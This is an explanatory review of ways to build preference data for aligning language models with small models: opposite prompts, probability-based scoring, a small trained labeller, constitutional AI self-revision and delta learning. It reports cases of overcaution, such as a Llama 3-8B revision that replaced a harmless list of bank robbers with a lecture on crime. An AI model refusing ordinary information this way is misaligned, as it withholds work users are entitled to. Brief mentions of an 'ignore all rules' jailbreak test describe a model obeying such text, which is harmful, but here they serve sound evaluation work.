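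The replies in these experiments were mostly short. Yang and colleagues suspect that asking a model which reply is better would work less well with long replies, even at 30B, because the model has to process both at once. Using opposite prompts avoids this problem because the model never processes the two replies together.

### How much random error can explain

The agreement figures above are for trained preference models. To check the labels themselves, Yang and colleagues trained another LLaMA-7B on human preferences and counted how often its preference matched each label.

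| Source of the labels | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Opposite prompts | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Their simple model of labelling helps to interpret these numbers. Let $d$ be the distance between the two prompts' average qualities, measured in standard deviations. Solving the earlier formula for $d$ shows how large a shift each accuracy implies:

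$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$$

For LLaMA-7B, an accuracy of 0.54 on harmlessness implies a $d$ of about 0.14, and 0.68 on helpfulness implies 0.66. For LLaMA-30B, $d$ is 0.36 for harmlessness and 0.91 for helpfulness. The value of 0.14 is surprisingly small for descriptions as blunt as "a very kind person" and "a really evil person". It means that random variation in sampling affected how harmless a reply was much more than the prompt did.

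These shifts are probably underestimates, because the reward model that checked the labels also makes mistakes. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the label's errors. A label that is correct with probability $a$ then appears correct with probability $0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$. Solving for $a$ raises the accuracies from 0.54 to 0.57 and from 0.68 to 0.80, and the implied shifts grow to about 0.24 and 1.19. For helpfulness at 30B, the accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.90 and the shift from 0.91 to 1.81.

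The correction matters for the suggestion that LLaMA-30B's pairs were too easy to teach a preference model much. The pairs can hardly be very easy if a quarter of the labels are wrong, but the suggestion is more plausible if only a tenth are. The 80% figure is only an illustration, so the data don't show whether the pairs were too easy.

For labels that come from asking, let $k$ be the standard deviation of the model's scoring errors divided by the standard deviation of quality. With normally distributed errors, the model's assumptions give

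$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{k}$$

The measured accuracies are below 0.75, the accuracy expected if errors were as large as the variation in quality ($k = 1$). On helpfulness, the 7B model's accuracy of 0.56 implies errors about five times as large as that variation, and the 30B model's 0.66 implies errors about 1.8 times as large. So LLaMA-30B was a much better judge of helpfulness than LLaMA-7B, but still a poor one.

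No value of $k$ gives an accuracy below 0.5, because larger errors only lower accuracy toward chance. Random mistakes by the reward model that checked the labels can't explain 0.44 either, since they move any accuracy closer to 0.5 but not past it. A habit of choosing option (A) would also give about 0.5, because the better reply is as likely to be (A) as (B). To get below 0.5, the labelling model has to respond to the content of the replies and tend to prefer the worse one.

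An accuracy of 0.44 can result from a slight but consistent bias toward the harmful reply. Suppose the model's score is the true quality multiplied by a weight $w$, plus random error. The formula then has $w/k$ in place of $1/k$, and an accuracy of 0.44 corresponds to a $w/k$ of about −0.19, so most of each score is still random error.

Such a pull can do more damage after training than its size suggests, because a preference model trained on tens of thousands of noisy labels can learn a consistent tendency but can't reproduce random errors, which mostly cancel out. This probably helps explain why 44% label accuracy on harmlessness led to a preference model with only 35.6% agreement, while 56% on helpfulness led to 60.6%. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different pairs and different judges. Labels from opposite prompts show no such gain on helpfulness, where 68% label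 accuracy led to 64.4% agreement, perhaps because the human-labelled test pairs were closer in quality than the pairs the prompts had produced.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of labels at 30B. If the 74% and 66% accuracies on helpfulness held for the same pairs and the errors were independent, the two labels would agree on about 58% of pairs and be correct for about 85% of those. Under the same assumptions, keeping only the pairs where the labels agree would make the data worse for harmlessness at 7B. The accuracies there are 54% and 44%, so about 48% of the remaining labels would be correct, compared with 54% for the prompts' labels alone.

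### Reading a label from probabilities

Asking requires a model to understand a question about two texts. The alternative is to measure how the model's own predictions change with the prompt. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, call their version direct large model alignment (DLMA). It generates a pair with opposite prompts, as RLCD does, and then uses the same prompts a second time to score it. One prompt describes an AI that follows strict ethical guidelines, and the other an AI that will produce anything regardless of morality. For a question $q$ and responses $a_1$ and $a_2$, the score is

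$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-,q)}$$

where $p_+$ is the positive prompt, $p_-$ the negative one and $\pi$ the model's probability for the whole response.

Suppose the first response has a log-probability of −60 under the positive prompt and −62 under the negative one, and the second has −45 and −44.5. The log of the first fraction is 2 and the log of the second is −0.5. The score is the difference, 2.5, so the first response is preferred. The second response is far more probable under both prompts, perhaps because it is shorter, but this cancels out because each fraction compares the same response under the two prompts.

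Strictly speaking, the score measures which response looks more like it came from the positive prompt and which from the negative. If one response came from each prompt and both arrangements were equally likely beforehand, $\sigma(R)$ is the probability the model assigns to $a_1$ having come from the positive prompt, which is 92% for a score of 2.5. The average score over many pairs can't be negative, because responses are on average more probable under the prompt that produced them. DLMA's score will therefore usually confirm the label RLCD would have given. It adds information when a response is untypical of its prompt. In the mailbox dialogue, for example, the joking instructions came from the positive prompt but may have been more probable under the negative one.

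A response typical of the positive prompt may not be the better one. Liu and colleagues admit that their formula is hard to justify directly, so they assume that a suitable pair of prompts exists for every quality. With such prompts, the more a word improves the response, the more likely it is under the positive prompt. Real prompts will only approximate this. If the positive prompt also makes the model more apologetic, for instance, apologies will raise the score, much as they did with RLCD's preference model when its descriptions mentioned politeness.

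DLMA then trains with a modified version of DPO. Ordinary DPO computes how far the model in training has shifted toward the chosen response. Call this shift $\Delta$. DLMA subtracts a multiple of the score, after cutting off extreme values:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta - \beta_1\,\text{clamp}(R)\big)$$

The higher a pair's score, the further the model must shift toward $a_1$ before the loss becomes small. For example, if $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and there is no cut-off, a pair with a score of 8 starts training with a weight of 0.69, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO, and a pair with a score of −8 starts with 0.31. DLMA gives doubtful pairs less influence but never reverses them, because the loss still falls as the model shifts toward $a_1$, even when the score favours $a_2$.

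Liu and colleagues tested DLMA with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the two halves of HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, another dialogue dataset, which they used to test harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the outputs. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses for DLMA. Most of the rest are ties.

| Size and opponent | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | HH-RLHF, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
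| 7B, starting model | 55 / 8 | 58 / 19 | 46 / 15 |
| 7B, asking (RLAIF) | 56 / 8 | 59 / 21 | 48 / 14 |
| 7B, RLCD | 43 / 25 | 41 / 27 | 39 / 21 |
| 13B, starting model | 57 / 8 | 60 / 15 | 52 / 14 |
| 13B, asking (RLAIF) | 55 / 11 | 52 / 14 | 47 / 18 |
| 13B, RLCD | 43 / 24 | 49 / 20 | 41 / 20 |

The published shares for the 13B comparison with RLCD on harmlessness, including ties, add up to 90%, so at least one must be a misprint, though this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

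At 7B, DLMA's margins over the RLAIF model are almost the same as its margins over the starting model, which suggests that asking the model which response is better achieved very little. Scores from a separate harmfulness model, where lower means less harmful, support the same conclusion. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the 7B starting model scored 6.28, the RLAIF model 6.12, RLCD 3.32 and DLMA 1.92. At 13B, asking helped somewhat more, lowering the score from 6.05 to 5.13. So a different research group, using a newer family of models, also found that asking hardly works at 7B.

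The probability score itself contributes less than the table suggests. When Liu and colleagues removed it and kept everything else, GPT-4 judged the full version better in 30% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF, worse in 17% and tied in 53%. Other parts of the method mattered more. DLMA won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a version that generated both responses from the same prompt, and won 42% and lost 15% against one trained with PPO instead of DPO. Part of its lead over RLCD may therefore come from the training algorithm.

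Liu and colleagues also claim to surpass training on human preferences. In their 7B comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, DLMA won 40% to 38% against reinforcement learning from human labels, which is close to a tie, and 45% to 34% against DPO on human labels. This is impressive for a method without preference labels, but the models were first trained to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from an OpenAI model. That training may have made both prompts more effective, and it means the experiment doesn't show what Llama 2 could do with only its pretraining.

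In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a more general claim for probabilities. They argue that predicting the next word already gives any language model a usable reward function. According to their proof, this reward is equivalent to one learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what reward would make observed behaviour sensible, and "offline" means that it works from a fixed record, in this case the human-written text that the model trained on.

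The proof, if it holds, applies equally to models with 125 million and 100 billion parameters. But the quality of a reward inferred from text is limited by the text and by how well the model has learned it. A small model predicts text less accurately, so its implied reward should be less accurate too, and the theorem doesn't specify how quickly quality falls as models get smaller. It is also unclear why a reward for writing as people do would favour the harmless reply, given how much harmful text people write. DLMA addresses this with opposite prompts that name the quality to be judged.

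### Training a small labeller on human labels

LLaMA-7B's trouble with harmlessness might mean that it is too small to recognise harm, or only that asking it in words is a poor way to elicit what it can recognise. Tao and Li's experiment with OPT-125M supports the second explanation. OPT-125M has less than a fiftieth of LLaMA-7B's parameters, but it judged responses well after learning from human labels.

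On its share of the 100,000 pairs that Tao and Li took from HH-RLHF, OPT-125M first learned to imitate the chosen responses and then trained with DPO on the human labels. A model trained this way can score any response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is OPT-125M after imitation and $\pi_{\text{trained}}$ is the same model after DPO. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one. Like DLMA's score, this one compares two probabilities for the same text, but the difference between them comes from human labels instead of two prompts.

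Tao and Li compared the larger models trained on OPT-125M's labels with copies trained on human labels for the same pairs. They measured quality mainly by "gold reward", the average score from a separate, larger reward model used in place of human judges. OPT-1.3B started at about 2.2 and reached 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Mistral-7B reached 7.90 with OPT-125M's labels and 7.19 with human labels.

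Tao and Li conclude that the small labeller can match or exceed human feedback. Their evidence better supports "match", at least for OPT-1.3B. When they repeated that experiment with five other random divisions of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, and the results varied between divisions by considerably more than the difference between those averages. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 prompts for each of five larger models, and the versions trained on OPT-125M's labels won close to half the time for each model. With 100 prompts, a true win rate of 45% or 55% would be hard to tell from 50%.

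The result doesn't depend on OPT-125M in particular. Labels from GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, which are about the same size, worked about as well. The labeller also didn't need many human labels. With only a sixteenth of the data labelled by humans, or roughly 6,000 pairs, OPT-1.3B still came close to the results of human feedback.

Using a larger labeller made little difference. OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, trained on the same human labels as OPT-125M, gave feedback that was about as useful. GPT-4, which was only prompted, did slightly worse in some comparisons. OPT-125M had learned from the labels what this dataset's annotators tended to choose, and GPT-4 had not. For this dataset, that training helped more than GPT-4's much greater size, but it doesn't make OPT-125M a better judge in general.

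OPT-125M's labels matched the crowdworkers' 60.6% of the time, compared with about 63% for Anthropic's own researchers. In one disagreement, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. OPT-125M picked a reply that recommends kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the crowdworker picked one that only asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. The gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher here, as it did in 44.3% of all disagreements.

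OPT-125M's errors were also concentrated on close pairs. On average, the response it chose scored 2.27 points higher than the one it rejected when it agreed with the crowdworkers, and only 0.36 points lower when it disagreed. The pairs where it disagreed were also harder for GPT-4. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 the same question ten times for each of 100 pairs from either group, and it gave its most common answer 84% of the time on the pairs where OPT-125M and the crowdworkers agreed, but only 66% of the time on the others.

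To test how much the kind of error matters, Tao and Li reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random, so that the resulting set agreed with the original labels exactly as often as OPT-125M's labels did. OPT-1.3B reached a gold reward of only 3.91 when trained on this set, compared with 4.84 on OPT-125M's labels. The gap was larger when training used only the labels that contradicted the crowdworkers. The model improved to 4.01 with OPT-125M's contrary labels but fell to 1.53, below its starting reward, with the randomly reversed ones. A wrong label does little harm when two responses are nearly equal, but a random reversal is just as likely to affect a pair with a large difference, so a labeller's overall accuracy is less informative to a developer than which pairs it gets wrong.

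OPT-125M judged responses written by Anthropic's much larger models. Tao and Li trained models to imitate the responses it chose before starting preference training on its labels. When OPT-1.3B skipped the imitation step, it reached a gold reward of 3.83 with OPT-125M's labels and 3.77 with human labels. With either set of labels, more than a third of OPT-1.3B's total gain therefore depended on imitating the larger models' responses.

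## Building pairs from a model's revisions of its own answers

A small model that can't reliably rank two answers may still improve one of them. If it rewrites its own answer to remove a fault, the developer gets a preference pair without comparing answers, with the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The label is correct only if the rewrite is better, and nearly all the evidence on whether such rewrites are better comes from instruction-tuned models.

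### Answer, critique, rewrite

The procedure comes from the first half of *Constitutional AI*. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour and sampled an answer. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised the user against the hacking.

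A critique request and its matching revision request make up one "principle". Anthropic wrote 16 principles, picked one at random for each round of critique and revision, and ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made only minor improvements. In a conversation about shoplifting, the model's second critique described the answer as perfect. The fourth critique was that mentioning the law might be too intense for young children, although the user had given no sign of being a child.

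Even with 52 billion parameters, the model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than its first answers. The rewrites could improve despite poor critiques because the revision request already names the kinds of content to remove. When Anthropic skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, large models did about as well, but smaller models did worse.

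These critiques came from a model that Anthropic had already trained on human preference labels for helpfulness, not from a base model. Only the labels for harm were missing. The model still sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a rewrite, until the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. They expected that a base model with extensive prompting could eventually replace it, but left that for future work.

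Anthropic also didn't use the first answers as rejected responses. It fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, and had the fine-tuned model write two new answers to each prompt. A model then labelled these pairs by choosing answer A or B.

### The first answer as the rejected response

Hugging Face's tutorial *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) pairs a model's first answer directly with its rewrite. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 42,600 prompts from HH-RLHF, then criticised and rewrote its answers. Half of the rewrites served as supervised training data for base Mistral-7B, and the other half as the chosen responses for DPO.

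In a small test of ten harmful questions, including one about how to tarnish somebody's reputation, the trained model avoided undesirable content on all ten. A comparison model trained without the rewrites did so on five. With a jailbreak prompt to ignore all rules, the scores fell to five for the trained model and one for the comparison model. But a model trained only to imitate the rewrites, without DPO, got the same scores as the fully trained model with and without the jailbreak, so the test gives no evidence that training on the pairs helped further.

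Pairs built from revisions can have flaws that pairs built from opposite prompts avoid. Some revisions began with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which would appear only in chosen responses, so a preference model could learn to reward them. Hugging Face added worked examples to the prompt to prevent these openings. It reports that small models in particular need such examples, a carefully written system prompt or some cleaning of their output.

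A randomly picked principle can also miss what is wrong with an answer. In an example from the forum post *contextual constitutional ai*, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked about stealing an iPhone from a shop. The model condemned theft, then gave a four-step plan that it called hypothetical. The principle picked for the critique was about misogyny. The model found none, but suggested that the word "distraction" might imply using a woman to draw attention, which it called far-fetched. Its rewrite kept the plan and dropped the condemnation. The post's author considers the rewrite barely less harmful than the original. It may even be slightly worse, but it would still become the chosen response.

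The author tried to fix this by having the model list the problems in its answer and then picking a relevant principle. The model listed no problems for about 60% of the answers. Even after the author discarded those pairs, the resulting model avoided harm on only four of ten questions under a jailbreak prompt, while the model trained with random principles avoided harm on all ten. The author judged these answers by eye, so the numbers are rough, but they give no reason to think that better-matched principles would solve the problem.

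### Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both halves of Anthropic's method with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first fine-tuned the model on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and used the result as the baseline. This model answered provocative questions from HH-RLHF, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to Anthropic's principles. This produced 11,000 conversations, and Zhang used 10,000 for supervised training and the rest for testing.

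In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o gave no clear preference, and trained the final model with DPO on about 5,000 of the rest. The model that wrote these answers had been fine-tuned on the rewrites, but the pairs did not include the rewrites, and Llama 3-8B did not label any pairs. The study is therefore evidence about a model learning from its own revisions, but only indirect evidence about using those revisions as preference data.

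| Measure | Baseline | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HeX-PHI) | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Harmful requests succeeded about 41% less often, a large improvement from so little data. The average MT-Bench score, Zhang's measure of helpfulness, fell by 9.8%. Most of the loss was on follow-up questions, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% on first questions. This may be partly because supervised training used single questions with single rewrites.

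One of Zhang's examples suggests another reason. A user asked which bank robbers were the most effective over the years, and the model started a list with John Dillinger. In its critique, the model found nothing offensive in the list but objected that the question seemed to admire criminals. It then replaced the list with a lecture on the seriousness of crime. The list was harmless history, so the revision removed useful information for very little gain in safety.

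GPT-4o's choice between two later answers to the same question was no better. It preferred one claiming that answering would take "an immense amount of research" to one explaining why robbers shouldn't be celebrated. Anthropic had developed its method partly to avoid such evasive answers. Here the stronger model's label favored the less helpful answer, so Llama 3-8B's size may not explain all of the lost helpfulness.

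The training mixture may matter as well. Anthropic and Hugging Face both mixed ordinary helpful conversations into supervised training, while Zhang describes training only on the rewrites. Hugging Face found no significant loss of helpfulness with a 7B model. *contextual constitutional ai* also mixed in some helpful data but reported a drop from 6.62 to 6.01 on MT-Bench. However, it compared its model with the official Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is a harder standard than Hugging Face's own baseline.

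### How a flawed rewrite feeds back

The final Llama 3-8B model sometimes failed to stop at the end of an answer. It invited further questions, wished the user a great day with a smiley, and then repeated both with slight variations. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the degeneration of models trained on generated text. He traces it to the first stage, where many of the rewrites contained repeated emojis.

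When Llama 3-8B ends a rewrite with a row of emojis, fine-tuning trains it to imitate the emojis along with the rest of the text. This makes repetition more likely in general, and according to Zhang, the model went on to repeat whole sentences. The fine-tuned model writes both answers in every preference pair, so either or both may be repetitive. GPT-4o judged the answers only on harm, so repetition was unlikely to make it reject one, and DPO can't discourage repetition that appears in both the chosen and rejected answers.

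A modest habit can be enough to cause a loop. Suppose that after each closing sentence the model writes another with probability $p$. The expected number of closing sentences is then

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

which is 2 if $p$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Each repetition also adds another example of the pattern to the text the model is continuing, which probably raises $p$ further.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. The evidence for this is weak, because Zhang ran no larger model through the same steps and doesn't report how often the loops occurred. Zhang instead compares the 8B model with Anthropic's 52B model, which had a different starting point, worked examples in its prompts and far more data. The emojis do show that an 8B model can produce bad training text and learn from it, but a larger model trained on the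 same rewrites might have learned to do the same.

Repeating the cycle is riskier. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), code models from four families trained on their own output for five rounds, and all ended below their starting scores on two programming benchmarks. Reviewing the output before training changed how far the scores fell but didn't stop them from falling. Llama 3-8B went through the procedure only once, and its visible defect was simple enough that a filter could plausibly have caught it.

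### Self-critique in four families of models

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested whether small models can write good revisions, but did not train any models on the revisions. They used instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that others had modified to remove the usual refusals, so that any improvement would come from self-critique rather than earlier safety training.

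Each model answered 90 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with its own automatic classifier. Fifteen requests came from each of six categories, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The model then criticised and rewrote each answer, and the classifier marked both versions as harmful or not.

All four models produced fewer harmful answers after revision, and for most of them the number fell by more than half. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved the most and had no harmful answers left in some categories. Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did about equally well overall, though Gemma did worse in the illegal activities category. Qwen2.5-7B improved only a little. It often failed to identify its answer as harmful, and occasionally its rewrite was worse.

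When a rewrite was still harmful, the model had usually either missed the harm or added a warning and left the harmful content in place. Cybercrime was especially difficult, because the models often justified their answers as educational. A pair whose two answers differ only by a warning would teach a model to add warnings rather than remove harmful content.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it refused, this reasoning often included questions about why the user was asking, which were usually missing when it complied. This habit may explain its lead, but it is a Llama model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so the habit probably came from that stronger model.

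The test may also overstate how well the critiques worked. The revision prompt included an instruction to refuse politely if the question was harmful, and every test question was harmful, so a model could pass by refusing, whatever its critique said. Without harmless questions, the results don't show whether the models would also have ruined good answers, as Llama 3-8B did in the bank robbers example.

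### What a rewrite requires that an opposite prompt doesn't

Yang and colleagues used opposite prompts, so base LLaMA-7B only had to continue a dialogue twice, without worked examples, and neither reply depended on the other. A model revising its own answer has to keep track of the question, its first answer, its critique and two sets of instructions. It also has to find the fault and fix it without damaging the rest. If it finds 70% of faults and fixes 80% of those, only 56% of the faulty answers improve. In the other pairs, both answers contain the fault, and the preference reflects incidental differences.

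Finding faults in an answer seems to be harder than fixing them. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B passed 4.7% of tasks at the first attempt and 4.6% after four rounds of unaided revision. When given the criteria it had to meet, it passed 45.0% after one revision. Llama-3.1-70B has roughly eight to ten times as many parameters as each of the four models that Chacón Menke and Phan tested. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the writer, especially in smaller models.

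Revising for harmlessness should be easier than RefineBench's tasks, because the principle already names the faults to look for. Studies disagree on how large a model must be to do this. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that models with at least 22 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, could avoid harmful output when asked. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) lowers the figure to 3.8 billion and attributes much of the success to safety training. If that is right, the threshold depends on a model's earlier training as well as its size, and a small base model has had no safety training.

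There is hardly any direct evidence on base models. The blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models* got the procedure to run with Llama-3.2-3B, but produced only 42 pairs, too few for DPO to have a visible effect.

One advantage of revision is that the rejected response is an answer the model produces when prompted normally. A reply to a negative prompt is bad on purpose, and may be bad in ways that the model's normal answers rarely are. Training on revisions therefore targets the model's actual faults, provided that the rewrites fix them.

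### Cleaning the rewrites with a stronger model

Zhang proposed having a stronger model, such as GPT-3.5, clean the rewrites before training. Zhang later tried this with GPT-4o-mini in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. The model removed emojis, repeated sentences and broken endings from the rewrites, and then from both answers in each preference pair, about 22,000 texts in all. Zhang instructed it not to add content or change how willing an answer was to help.

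Training on the cleaned data ran smoothly, and by the end of DPO the model ranked 68% of the pairs in the same order as GPT-4o. But Zhang had not yet tested the finished model for harm, helpfulness or repetition. Smooth training is weak evidence that the loops are gone, because repetitive text is easy to predict, so a model can learn it without instability.

By adding the cleaner, Zhang concedes that the 8B model can't control the quality of its own training data. GPT-4 had already supplied the answers for the initial fine-tuning and GPT-4o the preference labels, so a stronger model now helps at every stage. Zhang may be conceding more than necessary, because a short script could remove most emojis and repeated sentences. Zhang planned to compare such a script with GPT-4o-mini but hasn't done so. Neither the script nor GPT-4o-mini would fix more serious failures, such as a rewrite that still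 explains how to steal an iPhone.

Other researchers use the stronger model to teach revision. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two of about 30 billion. The models wrote their own first answers, but GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and rewrites that they learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites that a judge preferred to the first answer. It also penalised first answers that were worse than the untrained model's, because otherwise a model could make its rewrites look better by writing worse first answers. The trained models won 67% to 87% of comparisons against versions that were only prompted to revise. *ReAlign* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) instead trains a separate lightweight model to revise a small model's answers.

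Bell and colleagues also found that the reinforcement learning stage still worked when the judge was the starting version of the model being trained. A model of 7 or 8 billion parameters may therefore be able to do more of the work itself once it has been trained on enough good revisions, but in their experiments those first revisions came from GPT-4.1.

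## Learning from the gap between two weak responses

Small models often fail to improve on their own answers. In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed that a preference pair can improve a model as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one, even if both are weaker than what the model already writes. They called this the delta learning hypothesis.

They state this with a measure of quality, $\mu(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$ for which preference training takes the model beyond the quality of $y_c$, even though training it to imitate $y_c$ doesn't help because $y_c$ is no better than the model's own responses. This doesn't imply that every gap helps, and some of the gaps that Geng and colleagues tested did harm.

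### Bold headings and two tests with real text

The simplest test measures quality by the number of bold headings in a response. Geng and colleagues asked in each prompt for bolded sections and prepared responses with fixed numbers of them. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average afterwards |
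|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered its average number of headings, as expected. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, and reversing the preference lowered the average, so the increase came from which response was preferred and not from DPO in general.

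The model learned that more headings are better, but the pairs set no upper limit, so it went far beyond the examples. That counts as success here because more headings are better by definition. With a real quality such as caution or detail, going that far would make the responses worse.

For a test on ordinary text, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, scored by GPT-4. They removed responses from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, is rated 1091, slightly below Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 1103. Although the responses were weak, the labels for which one in each pair was better still came from GPT-4. Training the 3B Llama to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it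 to 59.0. The 8B version fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with imitation and rose to 64.5 with DPO.

Another test used no judge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, and the 8B model then trained on the pairs. No chosen response was therefore better than what the 8B model could already write. Its average across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven. Training it to imitate its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Chance could account for much of the 0.4 gain, although reversing the pairs moved the average in the opposite direction, as the hypothesis predicts.

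### Replacing the strong models in Tülu 3

The main experiment used Tülu 3's prompts and its starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had had supervised training but not preference training. For each of about 265,000 prompts, a small model wrote the chosen response and the next smaller model in its family wrote the rejected one. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the computation that the original recipe needed. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original chosen responses. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

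| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B did about as well as the original data. All the small models were instruction-tuned, so they had already learned from earlier supervision.

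The best result is a less pure case of delta learning than it appears from the averages. Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT overall but much better at some tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 31.2. Qwen was weaker on only four of the 11 benchmarks, and those four account for about 15% of the total gain. On the other seven, the student may have learned partly by moving toward a better model's responses.

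That can't explain all of the improvement. Training raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.2 to 36.1, while Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 17.8. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, training raised Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6, while Qwen scored 64.0.

The smaller gain from Qwen 2.5 1.5B is better evidence for the hypothesis because this model scored below Tülu-3-8B-SFT on nine of the 11 benchmarks, and the student improved on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 66.2, but the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8. With the Llama pair, the student's score rose to 81.5, although Llama 3.2 3B scored only 75.7. Slides by Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, list a GSM8K score of 46.4, apparently for a model that only imitated the weak responses.

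The recipe also worked on another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when it trained on its original preference data. SimPO, an alternative to DPO, raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 62.4 with the same pairs.

### Size as a label

These pairs were labelled only by the rule that the larger model's response is better. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, its labels matched this rule 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The main difference was on AlpacaEval 2, probably because GPT-4o's labels trained the model to write longer responses, which that benchmark penalises.

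If the formula for opposite prompts is applied to two models, an accuracy of 80.5% puts their average qualities about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The gap for LLaMA-7B's opposite prompts on helpfulness was 0.66 standard deviations. Using two models of different sizes therefore seems to have separated the responses more than changing the prompt did, though the comparison is rough because different judges checked the two sets of labels.

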